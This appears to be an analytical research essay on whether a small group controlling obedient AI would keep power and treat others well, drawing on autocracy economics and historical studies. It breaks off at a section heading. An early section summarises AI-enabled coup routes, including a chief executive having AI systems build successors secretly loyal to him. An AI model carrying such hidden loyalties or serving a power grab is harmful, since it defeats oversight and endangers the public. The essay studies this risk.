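# How stable and how benevolent would a small group in control of aligned AI be?

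## The scenario, and what "stable" and "benevolent" mean

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to reliably do what their operators intend. An AI that is aligned in this sense is obedient, whether its operators' aims are good or bad. It would run a secret police force as well as it would run a hospital if they wanted it to. Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about alignment failing, but a smaller body of work, much of it from 2025 and 2026, examines what could go wrong if alignment succeeds and very few people control the AI.

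Suppose AI can do the work of soldiers, officials, engineers and most other people, and does what its operators intend. Suppose also that one person, or a few who decide together, control enough of it to override everyone else. This group might run an AI company, a state or part of an army. How long would the group keep its power, and how well would it treat the rest of humanity?

Many people expect the worst from a small group in control of aligned AI because of the record of dictators. Others reply that dictators lived in fear of rivals who might kill them, and that someone with nothing to fear could be generous. It is hard to judge between these views while "stable" and "benevolent" can each mean several things. Some of the literature also builds stability into its definitions. The essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* counts only disempowerment that "becomes structurally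 entrenched", and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a grant-maker's call from 2026, describes a small group gaining "durable control". This is a sensible way to pick out the most worrying cases, but it leaves open whether a group that gained control would keep it.

### How a few people could come to control decisive AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI research organisation Forethought, describes three routes to a coup. The first is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. For example, a president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the army's robots obey his orders, and nobody settles what they should do when an order breaks the law. The second is secret loyalty. For example, a chief executive tells the AI systems that now do the company's research to build successors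 that covertly serve him. Those successors build the next generation the same way, and eventually an army buys the resulting systems. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. This could work even if the army has deployed no AI. The routes also reinforce each other, since whoever has sole use of the best systems is best placed to hide a loyalty in them.

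Nobody is in that position today, though control of the strongest models is already concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that some of their employees think are too powerful to release, according to Mills in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Only one of the company's five classes of common stock was for sale (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

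A company with the best model is still subject to a government, which affects who the small group would probably be. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that alignment works and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percentage points, because their government can see them becoming too powerful and can stop them. Nonplus says these are mostly gut estimates with wide ranges, so the order of the routes is more informative than the numbers. If that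 order is roughly right, the people to study are mainly politicians.

### Four things that can last

Stability can mean that the same person stays in power, that the same group does, that the regime lasts (the rules about who decides and who comes next), or that power keeps serving the same goals. Governments are often stable in some of these senses but not others. Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until he died in 1975, but his regime barely outlived him, and the country had a democratic constitution by 1978. In Mexico, a single party held the presidency from 1929 to 2000, although from the 1930s on each president left after one six-year term. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for nearly four more decades after Stalin died in 1953, but the ruling group broke up and some of its goals changed. Within a year of his death, his heirs had executed his former secret police chief and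 released more than a million prisoners.

With AI, the combinations could be stranger. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that human dictators die, but a government run by AI systems could keep a dead leader's values in force permanently. Forethought describes nearly the opposite case, in which a coup leader starts with human allies and later replaces even the closest of them with AI, leaving the leader in power without the original group.

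Longview Philanthropy lists three ways in which authoritarian institutions can end: leaders age and die, foreign powers intervene, or citizens rebel. A global regime built on AI might resist all three. The worst version is lock-in, in which nobody can change the goals of those in power for a very long time. But a regime that resists all three threats need not be locked in, because the ruler might change his mind. If one ruler held power for three centuries but revised his views every decade, the leadership would be extremely stable even though its goals kept changing. Whether that is reassuring depends on whether his views tend to get better or worse.

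### Motive, treatment and outcome

Benevolence is how well the holders of power treat everyone else, and it also needs to be split, into motive, treatment and outcome. A ruler's motive is what he wants for other people. His treatment of them is what he does to them, such as how much wealth he leaves them, which freedoms he allows and whether he jails them. The outcome is how their lives then go.

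The same ruler can do very differently on these measures. Suharto, who ruled Indonesia from the late 1960s to 1998, does badly on motive and treatment, because he and his family enriched themselves on a huge scale and the army he led killed around half a million people, perhaps more, on its way to power. He does rather well on the average Indonesian's income, which more than tripled over his three decades in office.

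A ruler can also do great harm without ill will. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev wanted Soviet citizens to eat as much meat as Americans did. The party chief of Ryazan province promised to triple its meat deliveries in a year, and kept his word by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which wrecked the herds for years afterwards. A ruler who truly wants his people fed could cause a famine if his officials made similar promises about grain, then overstated the harvest, and he took his share based on their reports. Something close to this happened in China at the same time, whatever Mao Zedong felt about the peasants. Officials overstated harvests, the state collected grain that villages needed to live on, and tens of millions of people died.

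How good an outcome seems also depends on what one counts. 80,000 Hours accepts that people under a tiny ruling group might live in better material conditions than the very richest do today, if the group allowed it, and still have no say in anything. It argues that even a well-meaning dictator could leave the world with a much worse future than it might have had, because fewer values would shape it and there might be less disagreement to expose mistakes. For example, the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians could have become permanent policy. 80,000 Hours calls this argument more brittle than the intuition that handing the future to a few people is wrong. Still, the argument implies that good motives and good treatment together don't guarantee a good long-run outcome.

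### What a ruler wants to give and what he has to give

A simple model helps separate two reasons a ruler might treat people well. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities.

A ruler controls resources R. He passes a share s to everyone else and keeps the rest. An extra unit is worth less to people the more they already have, and a logarithm captures this. The ruler also puts a weight w on the welfare of everyone else, taken together, relative to his own ends. He would then like to choose the s that maximises

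ln((1 − s)R) + w · ln(sR)

The maximum is where 1/(1 − s) = w/s, so his preferred share is w/(1 + w). If he cares about everyone else together as much as about himself, w is 1 and he gives away half. If w is 0.01, he gives away just under 1%. The share doesn't depend on R, though 1% of a vast R may be a lot.

But a ruler can seldom choose freely how much to give. He needs people to work, collect taxes and carry guns, and they stop if he gives them too little. The smallest share that keeps them cooperating is d, for dependence. He therefore gives either w/(1 + w) or d, whichever is larger.

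If w = 0.01 and d = 0.30, the ruler would choose to hand over only 1% but has to hand over 30%. His kindness has no effect on the result unless w rises above 0.43. If machines then do the work and the fighting, d falls towards zero and everyone else's share drops to about 1%, although the ruler's character hasn't changed.

| Weight on others (w) | Share given when d = 0.30 | Share given when d = 0 |
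|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 30% | 29% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

Something like d played a part in OpenAI's boardroom crisis. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed hard for his return, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts. The board had the formal power to choose the chief executive, but it could not defy the people whose work and money kept the company going. If AI systems had been doing that work, a staff revolt would have mattered much less.

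The model is crude and omits some things that matter. A ruler who needs people has a reason to pay them, but also a reason to frighten them. 80,000 Hours points out that autocracies repress partly to shore up the leader's power, so a leader who was certain to stay would lose that motive for jailing critics, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. A fall in d could therefore make people both poorer and less afraid. The model also doesn't fit a ruler who wants others to suffer. His w is below zero, so the formula for the preferred share no longer applies, and only d protects anyone.

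Much also depends on treating everyone else as a single block. If a ruler's concern grew with the number of people, even slight concern for each could lead him to give a lot away. Someone who valued each of eight billion others at one billionth of himself would have a w of 8 and would give away 89%. But it is far from obvious that human concern adds up like that.

The next two sections, on w, cover how much one ruler's character affects a country and what sort of character reaches the top. Since w can drift over a long reign and change suddenly when a successor takes over, the two sections after that cover long rule and succession. The report then turns to d, first among autocrats who need supporters and then among rulers who can do without their people's work. The later sections cover quarrels inside the group, removal from outside, the effects of security and abundance, and limits that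 others might set in advance.

### Why autocrats are the main evidence

Nobody has ever held the kind of power the scenario describes, so the evidence has to come from people who held something like it. Autocrats come closest. They made decisions for millions of people with few checks. There have been hundreds of them, and historians and political scientists have recorded how they rose, what they did and how they fell. Psychology experiments and company founders provide weaker evidence, because a student in an experiment might control another student's ten dollars for an afternoon, and a founder with a majority of the votes still has to obey the courts.

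No autocrat has ever been secure or ruled without human helpers. As Forethought points out, even dictators need people to serve in their armies, staff their governments and work in their economies. In the model, this means that dependence (d) was never zero, which limits what the historical record can reveal about rulers' character. The first two rulers in the table differ fortyfold in how much they care about other people, yet each gives 30%, so a historian who saw only their budgets could not tell them apart. Without dependence, one would give 1% and the other 29%.

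So decent treatment in the past is weak evidence of decent motives. Cruelty is ambiguous evidence too, since some rulers were cruel because they feared losing power and might not have been otherwise. To learn about character, we need cases where the ruler changed but the country's circumstances did not.

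## How much one ruler's character changes a country's fate

Comparing how a country did under different rulers can mislead us about how much a ruler matters, because rulers are more likely to lose power in bad times. High growth makes coups less likely, and American incumbents win re-election more often in a boom than in a recession. If a president loses office because of a slump and the economy then recovers by itself, his successor will look like a better leader.

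This is partly why people have argued for so long about whether leaders matter. In the nineteenth century, Thomas Carlyle saw history as the work of great men, while Leo Tolstoy thought leaders took credit for events that nobody controlled. Today the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson hold that institutions drive long-run development more than individual leaders do, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy*. Settling the question would ideally require leaders to change at random.

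### Leaders who died in office

The timing of a fatal heart attack is fairly close to random. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) listed every national leader from 1945 to 2000 in 130 countries and found 105 who had died in office, not counting leaders killed during coups. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassin may strike when a country is already in trouble. They also dropped deaths with too little growth data around them and a few that followed too soon after another leader's death. This left 57 leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. Heart disease was the most common cause, but several leaders died in air crashes, and an Australian prime minister drowned while skin-diving.

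For each death, they compared average growth in income per person in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Some of the changes were large. China's income per person grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after he died. In Mozambique it shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land and fought an insurgency, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But growth varies a lot in most countries whoever is in charge, so a few striking cases prove little about how much leaders affect it.

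Jones and Olken therefore needed to know how big a change to expect from chance. Suppose a country's yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly its typical distance from the average. An average over T years then has a variance of σ²/T, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/T. Their statistic J divides the changes they saw by the changes that chance would produce:

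J = average of [(growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/T)]

If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. For the 57 deaths it was 1.31, and a J that high would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A second test, which ranks each change against other changes in the same country's history, gave a figure of about 2%. Both results got stronger when Jones and Olken dropped leaders who had served less than two years.

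An excess of 31% may sound small, but chance is a very high bar here. In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, so luck alone typically shifts a five-year average by nearly 4 points from one period to the next. If each new leader is a random draw, the size of the leader effect, θ, follows from

θ² = (J − 1)σ²/T

With J = 1.31, σ = 6 and T = 5, θ is about 1.5, so a leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. The true effect is probably larger, because new leaders often resemble the ones they replace. When a leader dies and a similar one takes over, growth barely changes, even if both leaders have a large effect on it.

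The result also passed some sensible checks. Jones and Olken ran the same comparison at dates five and six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual, and slow growth did not predict that a leader was about to die. Deaths also changed growth without raising or lowering it on average, so the leaders who died were not mostly bad for growth or mostly good. (How often autocrats are good for growth is a separate question, which Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, studied across 133 countries.)

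The effect varied with the leader's power, which is the finding that matters most for a small group with aligned AI. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies that a one standard deviation improvement in leader quality raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. Over twenty years, that would make a country about 50% richer than it would otherwise have been. For the 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.00, so Jones and Olken detected no effect. Among the autocrats, the effect was very strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in countries with them. It was also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature than in those with one.

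This is the pattern one would expect if constraints limit how much a ruler's personal qualities matter. But the result for autocracies without parties comes from only nine deaths, and the comparison group has only fifteen. Countries without parties may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to how free the ruler is.

### How much of a growth record belongs to the leader

The economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings asked which leaders matter. They set out their method in *Shrinking dictators* (2017) and refined it in *Leader Value Added* (2020), adapting it from research on schoolteachers. A class's test scores depend on the teacher, the pupils and luck, much as a country's growth record reflects its leader, the country itself and luck.

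In the 2020 version they start with a country's growth in each year and subtract the average for its region in that year, so that no leader gets credit for a regional boom. They treat what remains as the sum of a leader effect, a lasting country effect and noise. To estimate one leader's effect, they take average growth during the leader's time in office and subtract part of the average under the country's other leaders. Then they shrink the result towards zero, by multiplying it by

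ψ = variance of leader effects ÷ (variance of leader effects + leftover variance of country effects + variance of noise/T)

where T is now the leader's years in office. The noisier the country and the shorter the reign, the smaller ψ is and the less credit or blame the leader gets.

In the simulations, leader effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, country effects 1 point and yearly noise 5 points. For a leader who serves six years, ψ, the share of the growth difference credited to the leader, is then about a third. If the economy grew 3 points a year faster than the benchmark, the best estimate is that 1 point came from the leader and the rest from luck and the country.

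Average growth in office is a poor guide to how good a leader is. In the simulations, judging leaders by it gave a typical error of 3.2 points, while assuming that every leader was equally good gave an error of only 1.5 points. Even the best method only reduced the error to 1.3 points.

In real data, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish a leader's contribution to growth from zero for only 44 of the 646 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete growth data. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the highest estimate among the 44, at 3.25 percentage points a year. Those with negative estimates included Idi Amin of Uganda and Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, but also Dwight Eisenhower, partly because the method compares him with European leaders during the postwar boom. Deng Xiaoping was not among those with positive estimates, because China's growth is very noisy and was also high under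 most of its other leaders. Easterly and Pennings accept that their method gives too little credit to a leader like Deng, who may have changed a country permanently.

None of this contradicts Jones and Olken. Leaders can differ a lot even if nobody can tell from the figures which ones were good. Easterly and Pennings estimate the standard deviation of leader effects at 1.33 points, close to the original estimate of 1.5.

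The evidence that autocrats affect growth more than democrats do is weaker. In the 2020 paper, the standard deviation of leader effects is 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In 2017, Easterly and Pennings got different results from different editions of the Penn World Tables, a standard collection of national income data. One edition gave about 1 point for both kinds of leader. Another gave 1.5 for autocrats and 1 for democrats, but other ways of estimating the standard deviation did not reliably confirm that gap. They also report that Johnson and colleagues re-ran Jones and Olken's test in 2013 with a slightly newer edition and found that democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats did not.

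A result that flips when someone revises the data is weak evidence, and autocracies' figures are especially poor. Satellite images of lights at night suggest that autocracies systematically overstate their growth. But the later comparison may also understate the difference. Easterly and Pennings count a country as an established democracy only if it averages above 7.5 on Polity, a scale of political regimes from −10 to 10. They group all other countries with the autocracies, including some that were democratic for much of the period. Jones and Olken drew their line at 0. If constraints are what matters, mixing half-free countries with dictatorships would hide some of the effect.

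So the finding that leaders matter is fairly solid, but these data only weakly support the claim that autocrats matter more. Better evidence for that claim comes from a setting where researchers don't have to rely on a dictatorship's official statistics.

### European monarchs

Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, studied 339 reigns in 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. They used the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century biologist who graded each monarch as capable, incapable or in between, and graded each state's performance in the same way. States tended to do better under capable monarchs. But Woods assigned both grades, and may have rated some monarchs more highly because their countries did well.

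Inbreeding offered a way around this problem. Royal families married their relatives for centuries, not knowing that inbreeding did harm, and the next in line usually inherited the throne regardless of ability. How inbred a king was therefore depended on his family tree, and arguably had little to do with how his country was doing when he took over.

Spain declined badly under Carlos II, who did not talk until he was four. His coefficient of inbreeding, the probability that his two copies of a gene came from the same ancestor, was 25.4%. The coefficient is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. Carlos II's parents were uncle and niece, but his coefficient was higher than that of a child of siblings because their ancestors had also intermarried repeatedly. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759 and had a coefficient of 3.9%, chose able ministers and was one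 of the most successful rulers of his generation.

Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to predict each monarch's ability. A monarch one standard deviation more inbred was about 0.3 standard deviations less able. They then tested whether this predicted ability was associated with the state's success. A monarch one standard deviation more able increased the state's territory by about 16% over a reign, and its urban population by about 14%. Neither measure relies on Woods's opinion of the state. Woods also believed that marriage within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so any bias in his grades for monarchs should have worked against the finding.

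Ottinger and Voigtländer got similar results when they repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from earlier generations, setting aside how closely the king's own parents were related. They did this because kings might have married their cousins when their country was weak, and so left a weak country to an inbred heir.

They also scored how tightly parliaments and other bodies had limited the monarch's power in the years just before each reign. When monarchs were largely unconstrained, one standard deviation more ability led to about 14% more territory, but when they faced substantial limits, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. In England, ability and success were correlated before 1600 but not afterwards, as Parliament gained power. The comparison between constrained and unconstrained monarchs is less secure than the main result, because inbreeding is a weak predictor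 of ability once the data are split. But the same pattern appears in the direct relationship between inbreeding and territory, and also when limits on the monarch are measured more crudely by how often parliaments met.

This makes the original claim about autocrats more believable. The monarchs lived centuries earlier under different institutions, and success was measured differently, so the same pattern is unlikely to have appeared in both groups by accident.

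However, the study mostly measures intelligence. Woods left moral traits out of his grades as far as he could, and Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that about three quarters of inbreeding's effect on a state came through the monarch's intellectual ability. Able monarchs helped their subjects by improving law and order and living conditions, and they started or joined fewer foreign wars. But they won more of the battles they fought, and their urban populations grew mainly because they took cities from other rulers, which could be very bad for people in neighboring states.

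### Would a ruler with aligned AI matter more still?

If a ruler's personal qualities matter more as constraints fall away, then a ruler with aligned AI and no constraints might matter more than anyone in history. The direction of this inference looks right. Rulers are limited both by people who can refuse an order and by states too weak to carry it out. Jones and Olken found no leader effect in the poorest countries, and suggest that weak or failed states may be the reason. A president whose decrees never reach the provinces can't do much good or harm there, even if no parliament constrains him. AI that did the work of soldiers and officials, and did what its operators intended, would remove both limits.

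The simple model of a ruler's generosity gives a similar answer, but with a limit on how much character can matter. If dependence (d) were 0.60, all the rulers in the model's table would have to give 60%, and their characters would make no difference. They give between 30% and 50% when d is 0.30, between 5% and 50% when it is 0.05, and between 1% and 50% when it is zero. Nearly all of the increase in the ruler's personal influence would therefore have happened by the time d fell to 0.05. If this is roughly right, character would come to dominate well before AI had replaced every soldier and official.

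In the model, lower dependence on other people can only reduce what they get, because it removes a minimum. The historical evidence also involves parliaments and parties, which can block good plans as well as bad ones, so losing them widens the range of outcomes in both directions. Jones and Olken remark that democratic institutions might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe, but might also have held back Lee Kuan Yew's successful ones in Singapore. A small group with aligned AI would escape both vetoes and dependence, so the range should widen at both ends but further at the bottom. Existing autocracies show some sign of a lower average. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu trace the poorer economic record of personalist regimes to some mix of low private investment, poor public services and conflict.

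The size of the effect is much harder to estimate, since growth depends on a ruler's competence as well as his benevolence. Aligned AI could supply much of the competence. Carlos II was incapable of governing and could not choose his ministers or keep them in power, but AI systems could have run his treasury well. With AI, a ruler who wanted his people fed could find out how big the harvest really was. The gap between clever and stupid rulers might therefore shrink, at least among those willing to take advice. But the ruler would still set the aims. Mao collectivised farming because he believed in it. An obedient system might have warned him that millions would starve, but if he had insisted, it would have collectivised the farms more thoroughly than his officials did.

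So the figure of 2.1 points of growth a year can't simply be scaled up. An unknown part of it reflects differences in rulers' skill, which AI might narrow. The rest reflects differences in their beliefs and motives, which AI would put into practice more fully. The evidence on monarchs suggests that skill used to account for a large part, but it is little help in estimating the effect of motives, because Woods tried to keep them out of his grades.

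Growth might also stop being a useful measure of how a ruler treats people. If machines do the work, output could rise just as fast under a callous ruler as under a kind one, but different people would receive it. Suppose two rulers have the same growth, but one passes on 1% of what he controls and the other passes on 50%. Everyone else is fifty times richer under the second, but a test like Jones and Olken's would find no leader effect.

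Leaders' deaths provide only thin evidence about how much an individual ruler affects the way a government treats people. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after autocrats died, which suggests that those rulers had personally shaped monetary policy. They found no unusual changes in civil or international conflict, but wars are rare enough that their test could easily have missed an effect. The test also did not cover jailing, torture or censorship.

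Removing constraints may also leave a ruler with less reason to use his abilities. The economist Xiangyu Shi studied democracies with term limits and reports in *Electoral incentive dynamics, leaders' capability, and economic performance* that the link between a leader's capability and performance is significantly weaker in the last term, when re-election is no longer possible. A ruler whom nobody can remove is in a roughly similar position throughout his rule. The comparison is loose, since an autocrat may work hard for glory or out of conviction, but it is a reason to doubt that a talented person would govern well merely because nothing stood in the way.

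All these estimates are about single leaders, but a few people might control decisive AI together. If four people shared decisions equally and their characters were unrelated, the average weight they gave to other people's interests would vary half as much as one person's, because the spread of an average of n independent quantities shrinks by a factor of √n. Extreme cruelty and extreme generosity would both be less likely. But people who take power together have usually chosen one another, so their characters are probably correlated, and one of them may well end up making the decisions.

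## How often autocrats turn out good, and who reaches the top

The research on leaders' deaths shows how much rulers differ, but not how many are good, because Jones and Olken's statistic rises by the same amount whether growth jumps or collapses. To guess how a small group in control of aligned AI would treat people, we also need some idea of the pool its members would come from.

Nobody can measure how much weight (w) a past ruler gave to other people's welfare, so researchers have looked at growth under autocrats, the state of schools and clinics, and what obituary writers thought of dictators' motives.

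### Good growth records and luck

Rizio and Skali examined economic growth under 661 autocrats. They counted a country as autocratic if it scored below 6 on the Polity scale, so some of these leaders ran half-free countries. They tested whether growth during each leader's time in office was so unusual that luck would rarely produce it.

A few autocrats would pass such a test even if none made any difference. Rizio and Skali set it so that chance alone would label 2.5% of autocrats as good for growth and 2.5% as bad, or about 17 of each. They found that 3.3% were good, which could be due to chance, and 6.8% were bad, far too many for chance to explain. They repeated the analysis in dozens of ways, for example by looking at employment or health spending, and never found significantly more good autocrats than chance would produce.

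More than 3.3% of autocrats may be good for growth, because the test can detect only very large effects. Suppose a country's growth has a standard deviation of 5 points a year and an autocrat rules for nine years, which is about average. His average growth then has a standard error of 5/√9, or about 1.7 points, from luck alone. He has to beat the norm by about 3.3 points a year to count as good, so the test would usually miss a ruler who really added 1.5 points a year.

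The results also depend on what autocrats are compared with. Because the regression has a separate term for each autocrat, it in effect compares them with democracies, where growth was about 0.8 points a year higher. If every autocrat lowered his country's growth by that same 0.8 points, the example above would give about 0.7% good autocrats and 7% bad ones. The 7% is very close to what Rizio and Skali found, so the surplus of bad autocrats may mostly reflect lower average growth under autocracy. The 0.7% is well below the 3.3% they found, so some autocrats may really be better than the rest, although the erratic growth of autocracies could also explain the gap.

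Rizio and Skali then asked whether the autocrats with good records had caused the growth under their rule. They used a regression discontinuity to compare growth just before and just after a ruler took power. Growth fell by 6 to 10 points when the bad autocrats took over. It rose by 3 to 6 points under the good ones, but these estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Rizio and Skali conclude that the good autocrats largely benefited from growth that was already under way.

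I would put little weight on this last step.

The standard errors were 3 points or more, so the comparison would usually have missed a real improvement of 3 points a year. Rizio and Skali also chose these leaders for their extreme records, so growth was likely to look different after the leaders took over even if the records were due to luck.

### Growth without benevolence

A selfish ruler may promote growth because he takes a share of it. In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) tried to distinguish such rulers from benevolent ones. They reasoned that if some autocracies grow fast because their rulers care unusually strongly about the population, those countries should also do unusually well in areas like schooling and healthcare.

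Millemaci and colleagues measured long-term benevolence using six ratings from V-Dem, a database in which experts score countries' political systems. Three ratings cover whether public spending goes to everyone or to favoured groups, and how equal access is to good basic education and healthcare. The other three cover whether leaders give reasons for important decisions, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments when making them. They combined the six ratings with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures as much of the variation as possible. The weights were nearly equal, and the average captured two thirds of the variation.

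In data on more than a hundred countries for each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s, growth varied almost twice as much among autocracies as among democracies, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points against 1.8. Economists call this the autocratic gamble, because an autocracy has a higher chance of either an economic miracle or an economic disaster.

There was no such gamble in long-term benevolence. The scores of democracies showed what statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance over those of autocracies. If F(x) is the share of countries scoring x or less, this means that

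F(x) for democracies ≤ F(x) for autocracies, at every x

and that the inequality is strict for at least some x. However high or low you set the bar, a democracy picked at random is at least as likely to clear it as an autocracy picked at random. Some autocracies still beat some democracies. But in the 2010s, Singapore was the only autocracy in the top twenty, in twentieth place, and Paraguay was the only democracy in the bottom twenty.

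One objection to this measure is that it includes respect for counterarguments, which is practically part of being a democracy. Millemaci and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the three ratings of what people receive, and democracies still dominated. However, this narrower measure did not help to predict public investment, as the original had, so there is less reason to trust it. Besley and Kudamatsu had earlier found that life expectancy and primary school enrolment varied more among autocracies than among democracies, which makes autocracy look like a gamble after all. Millemaci and colleagues reply that such figures change slowly, so they partly reflect earlier governments.

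The measure describes how people are treated and can't show motive directly, since a kind ruler of a broken state would score badly. But it makes self-interest a more likely explanation for most fast-growing autocracies. If so, we can learn little from their records about a ruler who could get rich without healthy and educated workers.

### The best case for the benevolent autocrat

People believe in benevolent autocrats because of a few remarkable successes. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) quotes the economist Gary Becker, who argues that visionary leaders can accomplish more in an autocracy because they can ignore legislatures, courts and the press. Becker's main example is Deng Xiaoping, who introduced private incentives to Chinese farming in the late 1970s, after which output rose dramatically.

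Singapore is probably the strongest case. It became rich and had little corruption during the three decades Lee Kuan Yew governed it, and its place in the top twenty shows that its success went beyond growth. Deng's reforms helped far more people, but they worked partly by undoing Mao's collective farms. Mao had been able to impose those farms because of the same lack of constraints, so his record counts against unchecked rule if Deng's counts in its favour. Botswana, which people often add to the list, has held competitive elections since independence, and Millemaci and colleagues cite it as an example of farsighted decisions in a new democracy.

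Easterly thinks these successes mislead people who start with the successful countries and look back at how they were governed. In his table of 102 developing countries, nine of the ten whose income per person grew by more than 4% a year from 1960 to 2008 were autocracies, but so were 89 of the 102 overall. An autocracy therefore had about a 10% chance of being a big success, almost the same as developing countries in general. All ten of the big failures were also autocracies, but with only 13 democracies in the table, that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

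Successes also get more attention. Easterly found that the *New York Times* published about four times as many articles on a typical successful autocracy as on a typical failed one. People tend to credit leaders too readily. In one experiment he describes, two groups, each with a randomly chosen leader, tried to solve a coordination problem. One group did better because of the difference in size, but observers attributed its success to leadership. The idea of a benevolent autocrat is also convenient for aid agencies, which give a lot of money to autocracies.

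As Easterly says, none of this proves that benevolent autocrats don't exist. Lee may well have been one. But someone deciding whether to trust the next unchecked ruler can't know in advance whether that ruler will be like Lee, so they have to consider how autocrats turn out in general.

### Do dangerous people rise?

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in their 2020 essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that malevolent people are more likely than others to gain power, because ruthlessness can help them defeat rivals. They call people malevolent if they score high on narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had these traits. Advanced technology could make such a ruler much harder to remove.

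The argument is plausible, but three of the worst rulers in history can't show how common malevolence is among rulers. Diagnosing dead people from biographies is also unreliable. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros instead used experts' ratings of politicians who had stood in elections around the world. Those with autocratic tendencies scored lower on agreeableness and higher on dark traits than other politicians. However, experts may rate a politician's personality more harshly if they dislike what he has done.

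Researchers have measured personality more directly in ordinary workplaces. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader.

Even a weak correlation between psychopathy and rising to power could matter when very few people reach the top, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose the correlation is 0.07 and a ruler is the one person in a million who rises furthest. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 2.4% of such rulers would come from the most psychopathic 1% of the population. With a correlation of 0.3, about 19% would. The share therefore depends heavily on how much callousness helps on a particular route to power, and it presumably helps much more in a violent purge than in getting promoted at an insurance company.

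### What dictators wanted

*Only In It for Power and Wealth?* (Thorsen, 2020) is the most direct attempt to measure dictators' motives. Thorsen used 695 obituaries of 297 dictators who held power at some point between 1945 and 2008 to judge whether each had mainly wanted power and wealth or had been ideologically motivated, meaning that he sincerely held beliefs about what a good and just society would be. She rated 25% as very ideologically motivated and another 44% as relatively so. Consistent with this, 29% of the 119 dictators whose obituaries described their lifestyle lived modestly. But only about 7% gave up power entirely voluntarily.

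A ruler can be ideologically motivated without being kind. Thorsen's top category includes Lee and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, but also Pol Pot, whose regime killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population. A ruler who only wants luxury has little reason to kill people who aren't in his way, but a fanatic may have a reason to. In the simple model, Pol Pot's w would be positive for some groups and far below zero for others.

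Rizio and Skali suggest that their growth-based count of good autocrats is an upper limit on the number of benevolent ones, since some selfish rulers also promote growth. But such a count would miss Nyerere. Thorsen finds strong evidence that he was sincere, yet he devastated Tanzania's economy.

Her figures are uncertain, because obituary writers know how a reign turned out and may infer good motives from good results. Her ratings of motive correlate at 0.63 with how popular the dictators were when they died. She checked fifteen of her ratings against detailed case studies, and they largely agreed. A second person who rated fifty of the dictators also mostly agreed with her, but tended to rate some of them as slightly more selfish. The evidence casts doubt on the idea that nearly all dictators are simply greedy, but we can't use it to work out what share of them cared about everyone they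 ruled.

Thorsen also expected a difficult route to power to deter people who mainly want personal gain, since there are easier ways to get rich than joining a guerrilla army. The evidence partly supports this. Dictators who had been in prison before taking power scored about half a point higher on a 0-to-3 scale of ideological motivation. When she ranked routes to power by difficulty, from inheriting it to fighting as a guerrilla, the link to ideological motivation was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Former guerrillas were among the least likely to step down voluntarily.

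AI could make it much easier to take power. A chief executive who made his company's AI systems secretly loyal to him would not need to spend years in hiding or persuade thousands of people to risk their lives. If Thorsen is right about hard roads to power, easier ones would let in more people who simply want power and wealth. They would also let in people too cautious or squeamish to lead a rebellion, some of whom might be fairly decent.

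### People who seize power and people to whom it falls

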